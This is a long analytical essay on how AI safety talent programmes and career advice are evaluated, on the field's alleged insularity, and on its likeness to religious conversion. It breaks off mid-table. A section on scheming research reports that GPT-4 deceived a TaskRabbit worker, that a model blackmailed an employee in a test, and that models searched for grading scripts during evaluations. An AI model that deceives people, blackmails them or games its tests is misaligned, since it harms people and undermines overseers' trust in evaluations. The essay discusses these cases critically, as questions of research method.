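A randomised trial avoids this problem by using chance to decide who gets the service. Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work that benefits animals, ran one to test calls of about an hour, similar to those at 80,000 Hours. The charity randomly chose 68 of the 134 applicants to invite, and 62 of them had a call. It emailed the other 66 applicants to apologise that it could not offer them one. Staff registered the study in advance and surveyed both groups six months after they applied.

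Animal Advocacy Careers found that people invited to a call reported taking more steps in their careers than the control group did. The share who had taken a new role that they thought would help them help animals was about 10 percentage points higher, as was the share who had held several in-depth conversations about their career plans. Their estimates of their own future impact also rose by about a quarter of a step more on the survey's scale. Attitudes differed little between the groups, and the difference in career plans was not statistically significant.

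However, many people did not complete the second survey, and more of them were in the control group. This differential attrition can create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose each group has 60 people and 20 in each find a new job, so the calls make no difference. In the invited group, 50 people answer, including all 20 with new jobs. In the control group, only 35 answer, including 10 with new jobs, because the others see no reason to help a charity that turned them away. The survey would show new jobs for 40% of the invited group and 29% of the control group. Differential attrition could also hide a real effect if the people who stopped answering were those whose plans had failed.

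David Reinstein, who had advised on the study, thought the dropout left it unclear whether the calls had any effect. Respondents in the two groups differed in characteristics that the calls could not have changed. He suggested a method that gives a range instead of a single estimate. In the invented example, an analyst would remove 15 people from the invited group to equalise the response rates. If all 15 had new jobs, 5 of the remaining 35 would have new jobs, and if none of the 15 did, 20 of the 35 would. The effect could then be anything from a fall of 14 percentage points to a rise of 29.

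Rethink Priorities reanalysed the charity's data using different methods and found effects of a similar size, but none was statistically significant. After running additional analyses, the charity's staff were somewhat reassured that the calls had helped.

The trial was also too small to detect modest effects. If 30% of the control group got a new role without a call, and everyone answered the survey, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be √(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/68 + 1/66)) = 0.079. The trial would have an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true difference were about 2.8 times that, or 22 percentage points. It would probably have missed the effect if calls moved one person in ten into a new role, which would be well worth an hour of conversation each.

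Staff also compared applicants' LinkedIn profiles at the time of application with those from 7.5 to 13 months later. This method does not rely on people answering a survey or being honest with the charity that advised them. Staff found the results promising but acknowledged that their judgements were subjective and that the period was short. Reinstein recommended repeating the check later with a rater who did not know which applicants had been invited.

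For AI careers, the trial is more useful for its methods than for its estimate of the effect. It shows that an organisation can randomise applicants for careers advice, and that it should plan from the start how to follow up those it turns away. But someone can join an animal charity within six months, while a physicist who decides to work on alignment may need a year or more to learn machine learning, so a trial of the same length would miss the physicist's career change. 80,000 Hours is also much more selective about whom it advises, and can introduce them to employers in a field with more money. Those introductions could make its calls more effective than the charity's, or its advisees might be so well placed that they need less help.

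### The case for a comparison group

In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety examined what 17 talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and ARENA, had published about their results. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave its full cost per outcome. Only AI Safety Camp, one of the cheapest, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The specialist estimated that at least $70 million had gone into such programmes.

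The specialist argued that placing someone in a job adds to the field only if the person would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Even a perfect study of participants' careers could address only the first condition, because the second depends on how many strong applicants there are. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's shortages, estimated that research programmes would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, but thought the field was short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If she is right, additional junior researchers might mostly displace other applicants.

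Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that its main goal was to get talented people into AI safety careers as quickly as possible, even if many would have got there eventually. MATS therefore chooses the strongest applicants. He pointed out that anyone with a full-time offer from a leading safety organisation would presumably take it instead of joining MATS, which pays less and is less prestigious. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but had not published the results.

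Kidd's first point is a fair objection to judging MATS only by the number of people it redirects. But an evaluator still needs a comparison group to tell whether participants found jobs sooner than similar people who were turned down. The specialist made the same point and suggested measuring the time to a first safety job. Coefficient Giving's investigations may answer the question well, but outsiders cannot check them.

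Kidd had stronger objections to randomising admissions. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and might leave if MATS assigned them fellows at random. The most important results, such as new organisations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear, and he expects AGI within a few years. One commenter who works in global health was not persuaded, because studies in that field often follow people for years before a funder spends millions.

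An organiser at ML4Good, which runs training camps, doubted that comparing borderline applicants would capture what matters. The organiser roughly estimated that the best three participants in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that those three are never borderline. The specialist replied that such people are the most likely to succeed without help. Both may be right. If so, a study of borderline applicants would help a funder decide whether to expand a programme, but not whether to close it.

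In response to the specialist's findings, ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application, and said it would try to follow up rejected applicants from its next intake.

### A study that programmes could run

The specialist proposed a regression discontinuity, which compares people on either side of an admissions cutoff. Applicants just above and just below it should be much alike, because small differences in scores are mostly noise. If the share who later work in AI safety jumps at the cutoff, the programme probably caused the jump. In its simplest form the analysis fits this equation to applicants near the cutoff:

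Y = a + τD + b(s − c) + gD(s − c) + error

Y is 1 if the applicant works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision and 0 if not. The applicant's score is s, the cutoff is c, and D is 1 for applicants above the cutoff. The terms with b and g account for stronger applicants tending to do better anyway. The number of interest is τ, the size of the jump at the cutoff.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme. According to MATS, the roughly 600 with the highest scores could apply to individual mentors, who ranked them, and about 120 received offers. To estimate the programme's effect, it would be better to compare the last people each mentor accepted with the first ones on the waiting list than to compare applicants just above and below the cutoff at 600. That cutoff is convenient because it depends on a single score, but people who only just passed it probably had little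 chance of an offer, so passing it would hardly change who took part.

A workable study could go as follows:

1. Several programmes agree on the outcomes and publish their plan before anyone looks at the data. The outcomes should include the number of months to a first safety job, and whether people went into capabilities research.
2. Each programme provides its scores or rankings for applicants near the cutoff, after obtaining their consent or checking that the law allows this use.
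3. A researcher who does not know who was admitted looks up each person's job on public profiles, which avoids most of the dropout that spoiled the animal advocacy trial.
4. When a participant gets a job, someone asks the hiring manager whom they would otherwise have chosen, and how much worse that person would have been.

No single programme has enough applicants near the admissions cutoff for a regression discontinuity study. A simple comparison would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 55% in the share working on AI safety, and a regression discontinuity would need considerably more. MATS admits about 120 people at a time, most of them well above the cutoff, so the study would have to combine several programmes and years.

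A limited lottery would give clearer results. Mentors could first take everyone they strongly wanted, then draw lots for the last places among applicants they considered equally good. If each round drew 20 names from 40, programmes would need eight or nine rounds between them to include 340 people in the draws. Few strong applicants would lose a place to chance, and no mentor would have to accept someone they had rejected.

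Either design would have another limitation, because someone who narrowly misses a place at MATS may go to ARENA or get a grant instead. The study would then measure how much better MATS is than the next-best option. That difference could be very small even if such programmes had together brought hundreds of people into the field.

### Whether recruitment strengthened AI companies

A programme that changes many people's careers could still do harm if those people help companies build dangerous systems sooner. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, gave this as a main reason for closing its Berkeley offices in 2023. In messages to the people who worked there, which Lightcone later published, he wrote that the two communities and ideas about alignment had "played a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would have preferred that none of the three existed.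 He suspected that hearing about the risks of AGI had made people more eager to build it, and noted that people who worried about those risks had done much of the work towards building it.

Habryka also criticised a well-known product of alignment research, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Habryka guessed that this method had removed an obstacle to selling language models and so attracted much investment. He also feared that it made unsafe systems look safe. The collapse of FTX had further reduced his trust. He felt only slightly better able to judge the character of Anthropic's leaders than that of FTX's, and thought that without trust in its leaders, Anthropic was just another competitor in an arms race.

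His colleague Ben Pace also had more practical reasons, such as the cost of running two sites. But he too objected that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the main projects likely to benefit from Lightcone's work, and he did not think either was built on the principles he cared about.

Habryka said he was very unsure how the world would have gone without the three companies, and wondered whether he was partly rationalising his dislike of a community that had become more professional. His account is good evidence of why an experienced organiser lost confidence, but it can't establish how much later powerful AI would have arrived without the networks, because nobody can observe that.

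One reply is that critics who blame the networks for the AI companies should also credit them with the field that studies AI's dangers. Habryka has since made this argument himself, though he still finds it plausible that the networks have done more harm than good. Asya, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker, thinks that without the movement, the world would have gained little time and faced the same risks "more blindly". She adds that early recruits might have sped up AI, but that it now attracts so much money from elsewhere that new ones can hardly do so.

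Disagreement over the method Habryka criticised has a similar cause. If alignment is fairly easy, techniques that make models do what people ask are real progress, and worth speeding up AI development somewhat. If alignment is very hard, these techniques may solve little of the problem while making AI more profitable.

In mid-2024, a LessWrong user urged 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on aligning very advanced AI, but reportedly gave it much less, and disbanded the team after its leader left. It had also pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, which made it hard for outsiders to learn what was happening inside. The user accepted that a few people with a clear plan might do good at OpenAI, but thought a public job board was the wrong way to find them.

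The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board agreed that OpenAI had behaved manipulatively and said he no longer trusted it to put safety first. He had already limited OpenAI's listings to information security and direct safety roles. He said that listing a role did not mean endorsing the employer. Critics replied that readers would see it as an endorsement, since the board described its jobs as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems. They also asked how he could tell a real alignment job from a capabilities job with a reassuring title. He relied mainly on the company's descriptions of its teams, and said he would reconsider if the teams' published research did not match. 80,000 Hours changed the wording of its disclaimers but kept the listings.

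The manager's distinction between a role and an employer is reasonable, because a security engineer who stops thieves from copying a dangerous model may reduce risk even at a reckless company. But the critics were right that the company's own description is weak evidence when the company's honesty is in dispute. One critic also asked whether anyone who needed a job board to learn about OpenAI was likely to do much good there.

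80,000 Hours gives a fuller defence in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024). Its staff think some safety, security and policy jobs at these companies are among the best available, partly because employees can work with the most advanced models. But they believe the great majority of the companies' jobs speed up the development of transformative AI, and they generally advise against jobs where that is a main effect. Some people they consulted warned that employees may take the risks less seriously under their colleagues' influence, or find the pay too good to leave.

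80,000 Hours also argues that people can't excuse taking a harmful job by saying someone else would do it anyway. A company usually offers a job to the applicant it expects to do it best, so the runner-up would probably get less harmful work done. The same reasoning supports placing good people in safety jobs, where the runner-up would presumably do less good.

The job board has since focused more on AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Since 80,000 Hours changed its focus in 2025, about 88% of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI. The board's manager hopes that people who take the junior roles still listed in the other areas will later use their skills on AI.

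In 2023, MATS answered a similar charge about its fellows by arguing that most would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical fellow was already a graduate student in a technical subject. It also paid much less than an industry internship, to deter people who mainly wanted a career in AI. Its staff estimated that adding one typical fellow to safety research was worth adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy problems left to solve and most capabilities researchers did work that mattered little.

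The last part of that estimate may not apply to the capabilities jobs that MATS alumni take. Three alumni of the first four programmes told MATS that they worked on capabilities, though two of them reported this too late for the 2024 statistics. One of the three jobs was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which trains the company's models from scratch. Such moves appear to be more common than the 2024 survey implied, as MATS later reported about one alumnus in a capabilities job for every eight in safety jobs. At that ratio, MATS would do harm overall only if the average capabilities recruit did more than eight times as much harm as the average safety recruit did good. Habryka would question this comparison, because he finds much alignment research "suspiciously indistinguishable from capabilities research".

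## Ethnography, co-authorship data and the charge of insularity

Follow-up studies track individual careers, while *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines the community those individuals join. They treat people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its epistemic culture is the set of practices members use to decide what is true, such as what they read, what evidence they accept and whose judgement they trust.

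### How the community passes on its ideas

Ahmed's team begins with a hypothetical computer science student, similar to Lena. The student joins a university group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the web forums, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job building language models. In their spare time, they read research posted on the same forums. The student's reading, career plan and view of the technology all come from one community.

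Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed worked with several co-authors, lists the four "core sites" the study analyses: online community-building through career advising and forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

Career advisers can pass on a ranking of the world's problems along with practical help. People who accept 80,000 Hours' ranking then meet its advisers' contacts, many of whom also accept it. This can make the field more uniform without anyone applying pressure, because people who disagree with the ranking can go elsewhere.

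On the forums, researchers get quick, detailed comments on unfinished work, and newcomers can read the exchanges. But existing members decide who may post on the most specialised one, the Alignment Forum. According to Transformer, authors need "significant trust" from members to join, and the site suggests earning it by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. Its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough, so a professor with years of published papers may first have to build a reputation with LessWrong's readers.

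The other three sites support the same culture. Members use forecasts to judge how urgent the work is, and research papers turn the worry into technical problems. Prize competitions pay newcomers to work on questions that the organisers chose. Ahmed's team also describes how grants from FTX's Future Fund strengthened the community in 2022, and notes that the community lasted longer than the fund.

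The podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describes AI safety as a community that sustains itself by reproducing its own urgency. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, gave Transformer an example of how this might work. A researcher who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to be "standing around writing", and so skip the outside review that might have challenged the forecast.

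The study is more useful for describing these practices than for judging them. Ahmed's team did not examine a second field in depth, so the study cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed. Economists and particle physicists also share values, reading lists and ideas about good evidence. The study also appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* that had its own viewpoint. Tech Policy Press quotes an argument that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" constrain what mainstream computer science can publish.

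### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring field that focuses on present harms such as biased decisions. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used 114 safety terms, 102 ethics terms and a language model to select 6,442 relevant ones. Papers with terms from one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and only 609 (9.5%) had terms from both.

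Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with a single paper. Of these links, 83.1% joined two people in the same field, compared with about half if authors had chosen partners without regard to field. The two fields were also further apart than chance would predict. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random.

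The method exaggerates the separation, however. People who write a paper together share its keywords, so they tend to get the same label whatever brought them together. An author whose papers contain only safety terms cannot have a co-author whose papers contain only ethics terms, so every link across the divide must involve at least one of the 2,328 authors (51% of the network) who had used terms from both lists. Half of the network's regular authors therefore had some contact with both subjects, although Roytburg and Miller call its structure "deeply insular".

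They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, and concluded that the connection between the fields depends on a few people. But with shuffled field labels the share was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from prolific authors who connect the whole network.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the papers' contents and included preprints, which Roytburg and Miller had left out. They used a language model to score how far each of 3,536 AI safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both. Based on these scores, 95.4% of the papers fell into a category called disengagement. Of the other 163, 59 tried to connect the two fields critically and 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were more likely to attack, while safety papers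 were more likely to build connections, so safety researchers ignoring everyone else does not fully explain the gap.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, which many technical papers have no reason to do. The size of the gap also depends on what counts as safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that covers any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. A study of biased hiring software would count as safety research under this definition, which they say conflicts with how many safety researchers talk about their field.

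None of these studies recorded how anyone entered the field. A researcher who published a paper on fooling image classifiers would count as a safety author whether she came through a reading group or her doctoral supervisor. Separate departments, training and funding could produce the same gap even if effective altruism had never existed. On the other hand, conference proceedings leave out forum posts, so Roytburg and Miller may have missed the most inward-looking researchers. Researchers could test the charge better by asking safety authors how they entered the field, then checking whether those who came through the networks have fewer outside co-authors than the rest.

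### Shared recruitment and shared assumptions

Insularity means recruiting, publishing, funding and socialising mostly within one group, with little scrutiny from outside it. Critics who accuse AI safety of this argue that people who enter through the same networks bring the same assumptions, then review one another's work too kindly and depend on a few funders who think as they do. As a result, they say, the field makes mistakes that an outsider would have caught.

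MATS has the most detailed figures on how much contacts matter when newcomers apply. MATS asks applicants for two references. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, an unsigned analysis of the programme's internal records, covers 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. It counts applicants as "ranked" if at least one mentor's team put them on its list of candidates:

| Where a referee worked | Applicants with such a referee | Ranked, with such a referee | Ranked, without one |
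|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| University AI or machine learning department | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| AI or machine learning company | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

Applicants with a referee at a safety organisation were almost three times as likely to be ranked, but people who have already worked with such an organisation may be better prepared. Among applicants for empirical research who reached the last stage, such a reference only weakly predicted who was ranked. Given one ranked and one unranked applicant, it would identify the ranked one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most ranked applicants (140 of 189) had no referee at a safety organisation.

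MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* tests whether these references identified better researchers. In an earlier cohort, mentors gave an average of 7.65 out of 10 to the 32 fellows with a referee at a safety organisation and 7.31 to the other 54. Once the central reviewers' scores were accounted for, the reference added nothing to the prediction of mentors' ratings. Mentors also assess "mission alignment", according to MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, so their ratings are not a neutral measure of research ability. The overview of these analyses, MATS (2026), still recommends pointing such references out to mentors' teams, which could give more weight to information the teams mostly have already.

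References seem to matter more when people apply for jobs. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that "the dominant hiring signal" was having worked with a candidate or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. Few senior researchers have time to supervise, so organisations want people who need little help, and they feel they cannot risk a bad hire. Ordinary academic references count for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

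This supports the reply that a small field has to rely on trust. It also means excellent references may not help an able student from an unfamiliar university. MATS Research proposes that mentors complete a standard evaluation of each fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence. Employers could then compare candidates more fairly, but known mentors would have even more influence over who gets hired.

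The records also contain more direct evidence of selection for shared views. MATS asked applicants to rank AI risks, then scored how closely their answers matched a reference order. According to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors' teams ranked 3.8% of applicants in the fifth that matched it least and 15.1% in the fifth that matched it best. Some of this may reflect knowledge, since people who have studied the field are more likely to know the usual order. But an expert with good reasons for a different order could score no better than someone who guessed. How many kinds of AI safety activity applicants had taken part in hardly predicted whether they were ranked, so agreement seems to have counted for more than previous involvement.

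People who agree about the main risks of AI can still disagree about much else. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts, who were asked to give their own views without deferring to others, and describes a field more divided than outsiders might expect. People in the networks also disagree about whether AI companies should employ safety researchers and whether a leading alignment method does more harm than good. They share more basic assumptions, such as that very powerful AI may come soon and could be catastrophic, and these are the ones an outsider would be most likely to question.

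### Review and funding

David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, has criticised the field's publishing habits on LessWrong itself. In 2023 he listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding machine learning conferences and journals. Some said they were busy or did not know how to write such papers. Another reason was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me", which is close to an admission of insularity.

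Those who prefer the forums reply that conventional review is slow and often poor. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world". Some reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews, which the ICML conference has condemned. Researchers throughout machine learning, not just in safety, now post papers online before review.

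Forum readers can find a coding mistake or a weak argument sooner than a journal's reviewers, but they are less likely to question an assumption that most of them share. Conference reviewers may not be careful, but they are more likely to include someone who doubts that the problem exists. The field could benefit from both kinds of criticism, and a paper can receive both if its authors post it on a forum before submitting it.

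Researchers inside companies face another kind of pressure. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering. Another former researcher said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. This pressure would make published work too reassuring, whereas critics of the networks usually expect the networks to exaggerate the danger.

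*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is small, so the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%, and only one person coded the papers. Navaie, a professor at Lancaster University who, according to MATS, also leads its residency programme, says that independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI research too, so insularity may not explain its absence from these papers.

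Funders could narrow the field's ideas by paying for what they already believe in. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explain the appeal of mechanistic interpretability to academics in practical terms: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

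These complaints are good evidence that money affected what people studied, but not that the subject was a bad choice. Google DeepMind, one of the field's largest employers, has since scaled back some of its work in the area, so insiders can change direction. A small nonprofit would find this harder if its only funder still favoured the old approach. Federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment, so such organisations have few other places to apply for funding.

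### The comparison with ape language

The best-documented case of possible errors is research on "scheming", which means an AI system secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so they are outside the networks' nonprofits but know the field well.

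Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child, and over several years she learned 132 signs. When she saw a swan and signed "water bird", it looked as though she had invented a phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that Nim, the chimpanzee in his project, would one day interpret for apes in the wild. He then recorded all of Nim's exchanges with the trainers and counted the signs. The trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and one 16-sign "sentence" was just repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published these results, funders withdrew from the field.

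Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of scheming:

- Researchers rely on anecdotes. In a famous example, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, and had to browse the web on the model's behalf.
- Many studies lack a proper control. When a model told to give wrong answers gives them, it may only be following instructions.
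- The theory is often unclear. A model told to finish its task at all costs and also to shut down has two conflicting orders. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether it would waver in the same way over which of two desserts to recommend.
- Authors describe models as "pretending" or "willing" when a simpler description would fit. A study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, though they might just have been bad moves.

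Summerfield and colleagues note that, as far as they could see, none of the main studies they reviewed had been formally peer reviewed. Most came from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a "tight-knit community" that thought AGI might be near. They present groupthink as a risk but do not measure its effect. They add that some scheming research already follows good practice, and that they want better methods because they take the danger of scheming seriously.

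The history they tell only partly supports the idea that outsiders catch what insiders miss. Terrace was an insider who had badly wanted Nim to succeed, and he found the problem by changing his methods. In research on scheming, too, some of the criticism relies on what the original researchers disclosed. In one study, a model blackmailed an employee, and the researchers acknowledged that the scenario had ruled out other ways to reach the goal. Apollo Research warned that one of its widely cited notes was less rigorous than its usual papers. Later writers, including journalists, sometimes ignored such caveats.

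The critique is also about the evidence available in mid-2025. By December of that year, Hobbhahn was describing models that searched for the grading scripts during tests, which is harder to dismiss as obedience to a contrived story. Whether such behaviour should be called "scheming" is a separate question, and the advice about controls still applies.

Summerfield and colleagues argue convincingly that the early studies had methodological faults, but less convincingly that a close community caused them. Researchers elsewhere in machine learning also publish quickly and choose striking examples. A fairer test would be to give reviewers anonymized papers on the same subject by network members and by other researchers, and compare how many serious errors they find in each group's papers.

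### Outside applicants and explicit norms

Defenders say the networks built separate institutions because universities would not take alignment seriously. That was largely true until the early 2020s, and it explains how the field became insular. It is a weaker reason for the field to remain insular now that computer science departments teach the subject and students want to study it.

They can also point to the steep rise in applications to MATS, but the programme rejects most applicants, so the mix of people it admits matters more than the number who apply. MATS says in its call for early 2027 that it looks for people "traditional pipelines might overlook", including technical researchers with no experience of machine learning. Its staff now include a former baseball analyst and a former diplomat, though several of the staff took BlueDot courses first. People from very different professions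 may therefore still learn about AI risk from the same few courses.

Recruiting a wider range of people would not guarantee better checks on research, so some critics want explicit rules. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs, compare it with a control and avoid claims about a model's intentions that the evidence cannot support. Roytburg and Miller propose conference tracks with reviewers from both safety and ethics.

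Under Navaie's eight-principle code, researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, publish failed experiments and disclose their funding. For any major safety claim, they would commission at least one independent team to try to prove it wrong. Graded disclosure rules would let them withhold dangerous or commercially confidential details if they explained what was missing and why. In a trial on eight papers, raters applying the code agreed well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This consistency does not show that following the code improves research.

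Navaie recognises that whoever adopts the code first will be at a disadvantage. A laboratory that waits for a hostile replication publishes later than its rivals and may have to announce that its result failed. Funders could remove much of this disadvantage by requiring replications from everyone and paying for them. The concentration of funding that critics object to would make such a rule unusually easy to introduce, because so many alignment nonprofits depend on Coefficient Giving.

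## Does recruitment resemble religious conversion?

Some people who find AI safety insular go further and compare it to a religion. Naomi Saphra described how the field looked from outside, telling Transformer that academics reacted as they would to someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Émile Torres, who has studied the effective altruist and rationalist communities for years, thinks the likeness is real. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping beliefs about the future, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they say drive the race to build AGI. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres calls the bundle a "secular religion" and describes a "clash of eschatologies" (rival doctrines about the end of the world) within it. Critics,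 especially people who hold these beliefs, find the category too broad or slanted to be useful.

*The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), a press article about the rationalists, describes Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which an all-powerful AI punishes everyone who did not do all they could to create it. This is weak evidence of faith, despite the clear parallel with hell, because the article mentions it on account of Elon Musk and the singer Grimes, who met after making the same joke about it. Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI musing that the most successful founders want to create "something closer to a religion" and find that a company is the easiest way to do it. It also cites work by Claudia Haupt and Margaret Hu that likens technology firms to a religious establishment.

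These comparisons mostly concern what people believe and how much power companies have. Epidemiologists and nuclear planners also talk about catastrophe, so apocalyptic themes cannot show how a doctoral student changed subject. Sociologists of religion have studied how people join religious groups, and evidence can contradict their theories.

### Lofland and Stark's seven conditions

Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, define conversion as giving up one ordered view of the world for another. They studied a small group on the American West Coast, the early followers of the Korean religious leader Sun Myung Moon, who expected God to restore the world to the state of the Garden of Eden by 1967. The group had 21 converts by mid-1963, and Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of them. They concluded that a convert had to meet six conditions to accept the doctrine sincerely,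 and a seventh to devote their life to it:

1. Tension. Converts had long felt a painful gap between the lives they wanted and the lives they had. One man who could barely read saw himself as an intellectual and an inventor.
2. A religious approach to problems. They looked for causes and remedies in an unseen realm, while most Americans with similar troubles turned to psychiatry, politics or practical steps such as divorce.
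3. Seeking. They had found ordinary churches inadequate and were trying others. One went to a Religious Science service in the morning and a fundamentalist one in the evening.
4. A turning point. They met the group just after moving, losing a job, or finishing or failing a course. Two were university students in their last semester with vague plans.
5. Bonds with members. They grew fond of someone in the group while still doubting its message.
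6. Weak ties outside. They had no close friends or relatives nearby who might object, or they avoided telling them. One newly married student gave up the group for his wife, although he still thought its message was probably true.
7. Intensive interaction. Daily contact turned people who merely agreed into people who gave the group their time and money. Several early believers did so only after the group's missionary moved into a house among them.

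Lofland and Stark summed up the fifth condition by writing that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." They warned that a model based on one small group might not apply widely.

In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (1980), Snow and Phillips tested that model on Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement that Snow had observed in America for a year and a half. In 69% of the 504 testimonies they sampled from the movement's newspaper, members recalled "spiritual" problems before they joined, such as a lack of purpose. The average member mentioned about three problems of any kind. But in a 1957 survey, about 41% of American adults reported marital problems, and 19% had at some time felt on the verge of a nervous breakdown. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether such problems make people more likely to convert. Converts may also remember their old lives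 as worse than they seemed at the time. Snow and Phillips found little support for the model as a whole and judged only bonds with members and intensive interaction essential.

According to Snow and Phillips, Lofland at first suggested that the model was universal. Breschel reports in an encyclopedia of religion that by 1978 Lofland maintained he had meant it only as an example of how to build a model for one movement.

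### Ties also predict who joins secular causes

Sociologists, including Doug McAdam, have found that people with ties to a movement are far more likely to join it than isolated people are. McAdam's *Beyond Structural Analysis* (2001) counts more than a dozen studies showing this. One of them, *Social Networks and Social Movements* (Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson, 1980), shifted attention from recruits' psychology to the people they knew. These findings contradicted what McAdam was taught in a university course in abnormal psychology in 1971, when he was active in the movement against the Vietnam War. The course attributed joining such movements to personal pathology and social breakdown.

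McAdam's best-known evidence comes from Freedom Summer, a 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi that exposed its volunteers to real danger. McAdam compared the applications of 720 people who went with those of 241 who applied but did not turn up. Both groups had shown some belief in the cause by applying. The people who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had stronger and more numerous ties to other participants. *Activism and social linkages* (Milan, 2017) reproduces a passage from a 1988 book in which McAdam adds that the volunteers were not appreciably more committed than the no-shows, but that their ties put them "in a better position to act on their commitment."

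The no-shows give this study a comparison group, which most research on recruitment lacks. Sociologists usually survey activists after they have joined and find that many knew someone in the movement. McAdam points out that plenty of people who stayed away probably knew someone too, and may have had parents or partners who objected. He and Ronnelle Paulsen proposed that friendship leads to activism when someone asks the person to take part, the person comes to see the cause as part of who they are, the people who matter to that identity approve, and nobody else important to them strongly objects.

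Lena, the invented vision researcher, would meet all four if a friend invited her to the reading group, she decided that a careful scientist ought to study how AI systems fail, her supervisor agreed, and her parents didn't mind. None of this is religious, and someone joining a campaign to save a local library could just as easily meet all four.

### The conditions applied to alignment researchers

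No one has run Lofland and Stark's model on a sample of alignment researchers. The surveys and career accounts allow a rough check:

| Condition | Evidence on people who entered alignment research | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tension | A few were unhappy in their doctorates, but nobody has compared them with other students | Open |
| Religious approach to problems | They give technical and moral arguments, with no appeal to spirits or a cosmic purpose | Contradicted |
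| Seeking | Many effective altruists favoured another cause first, which could be restlessness or comparison | Open |
| Turning point | Several entered on graduating or leaving a doctorate | Supported |
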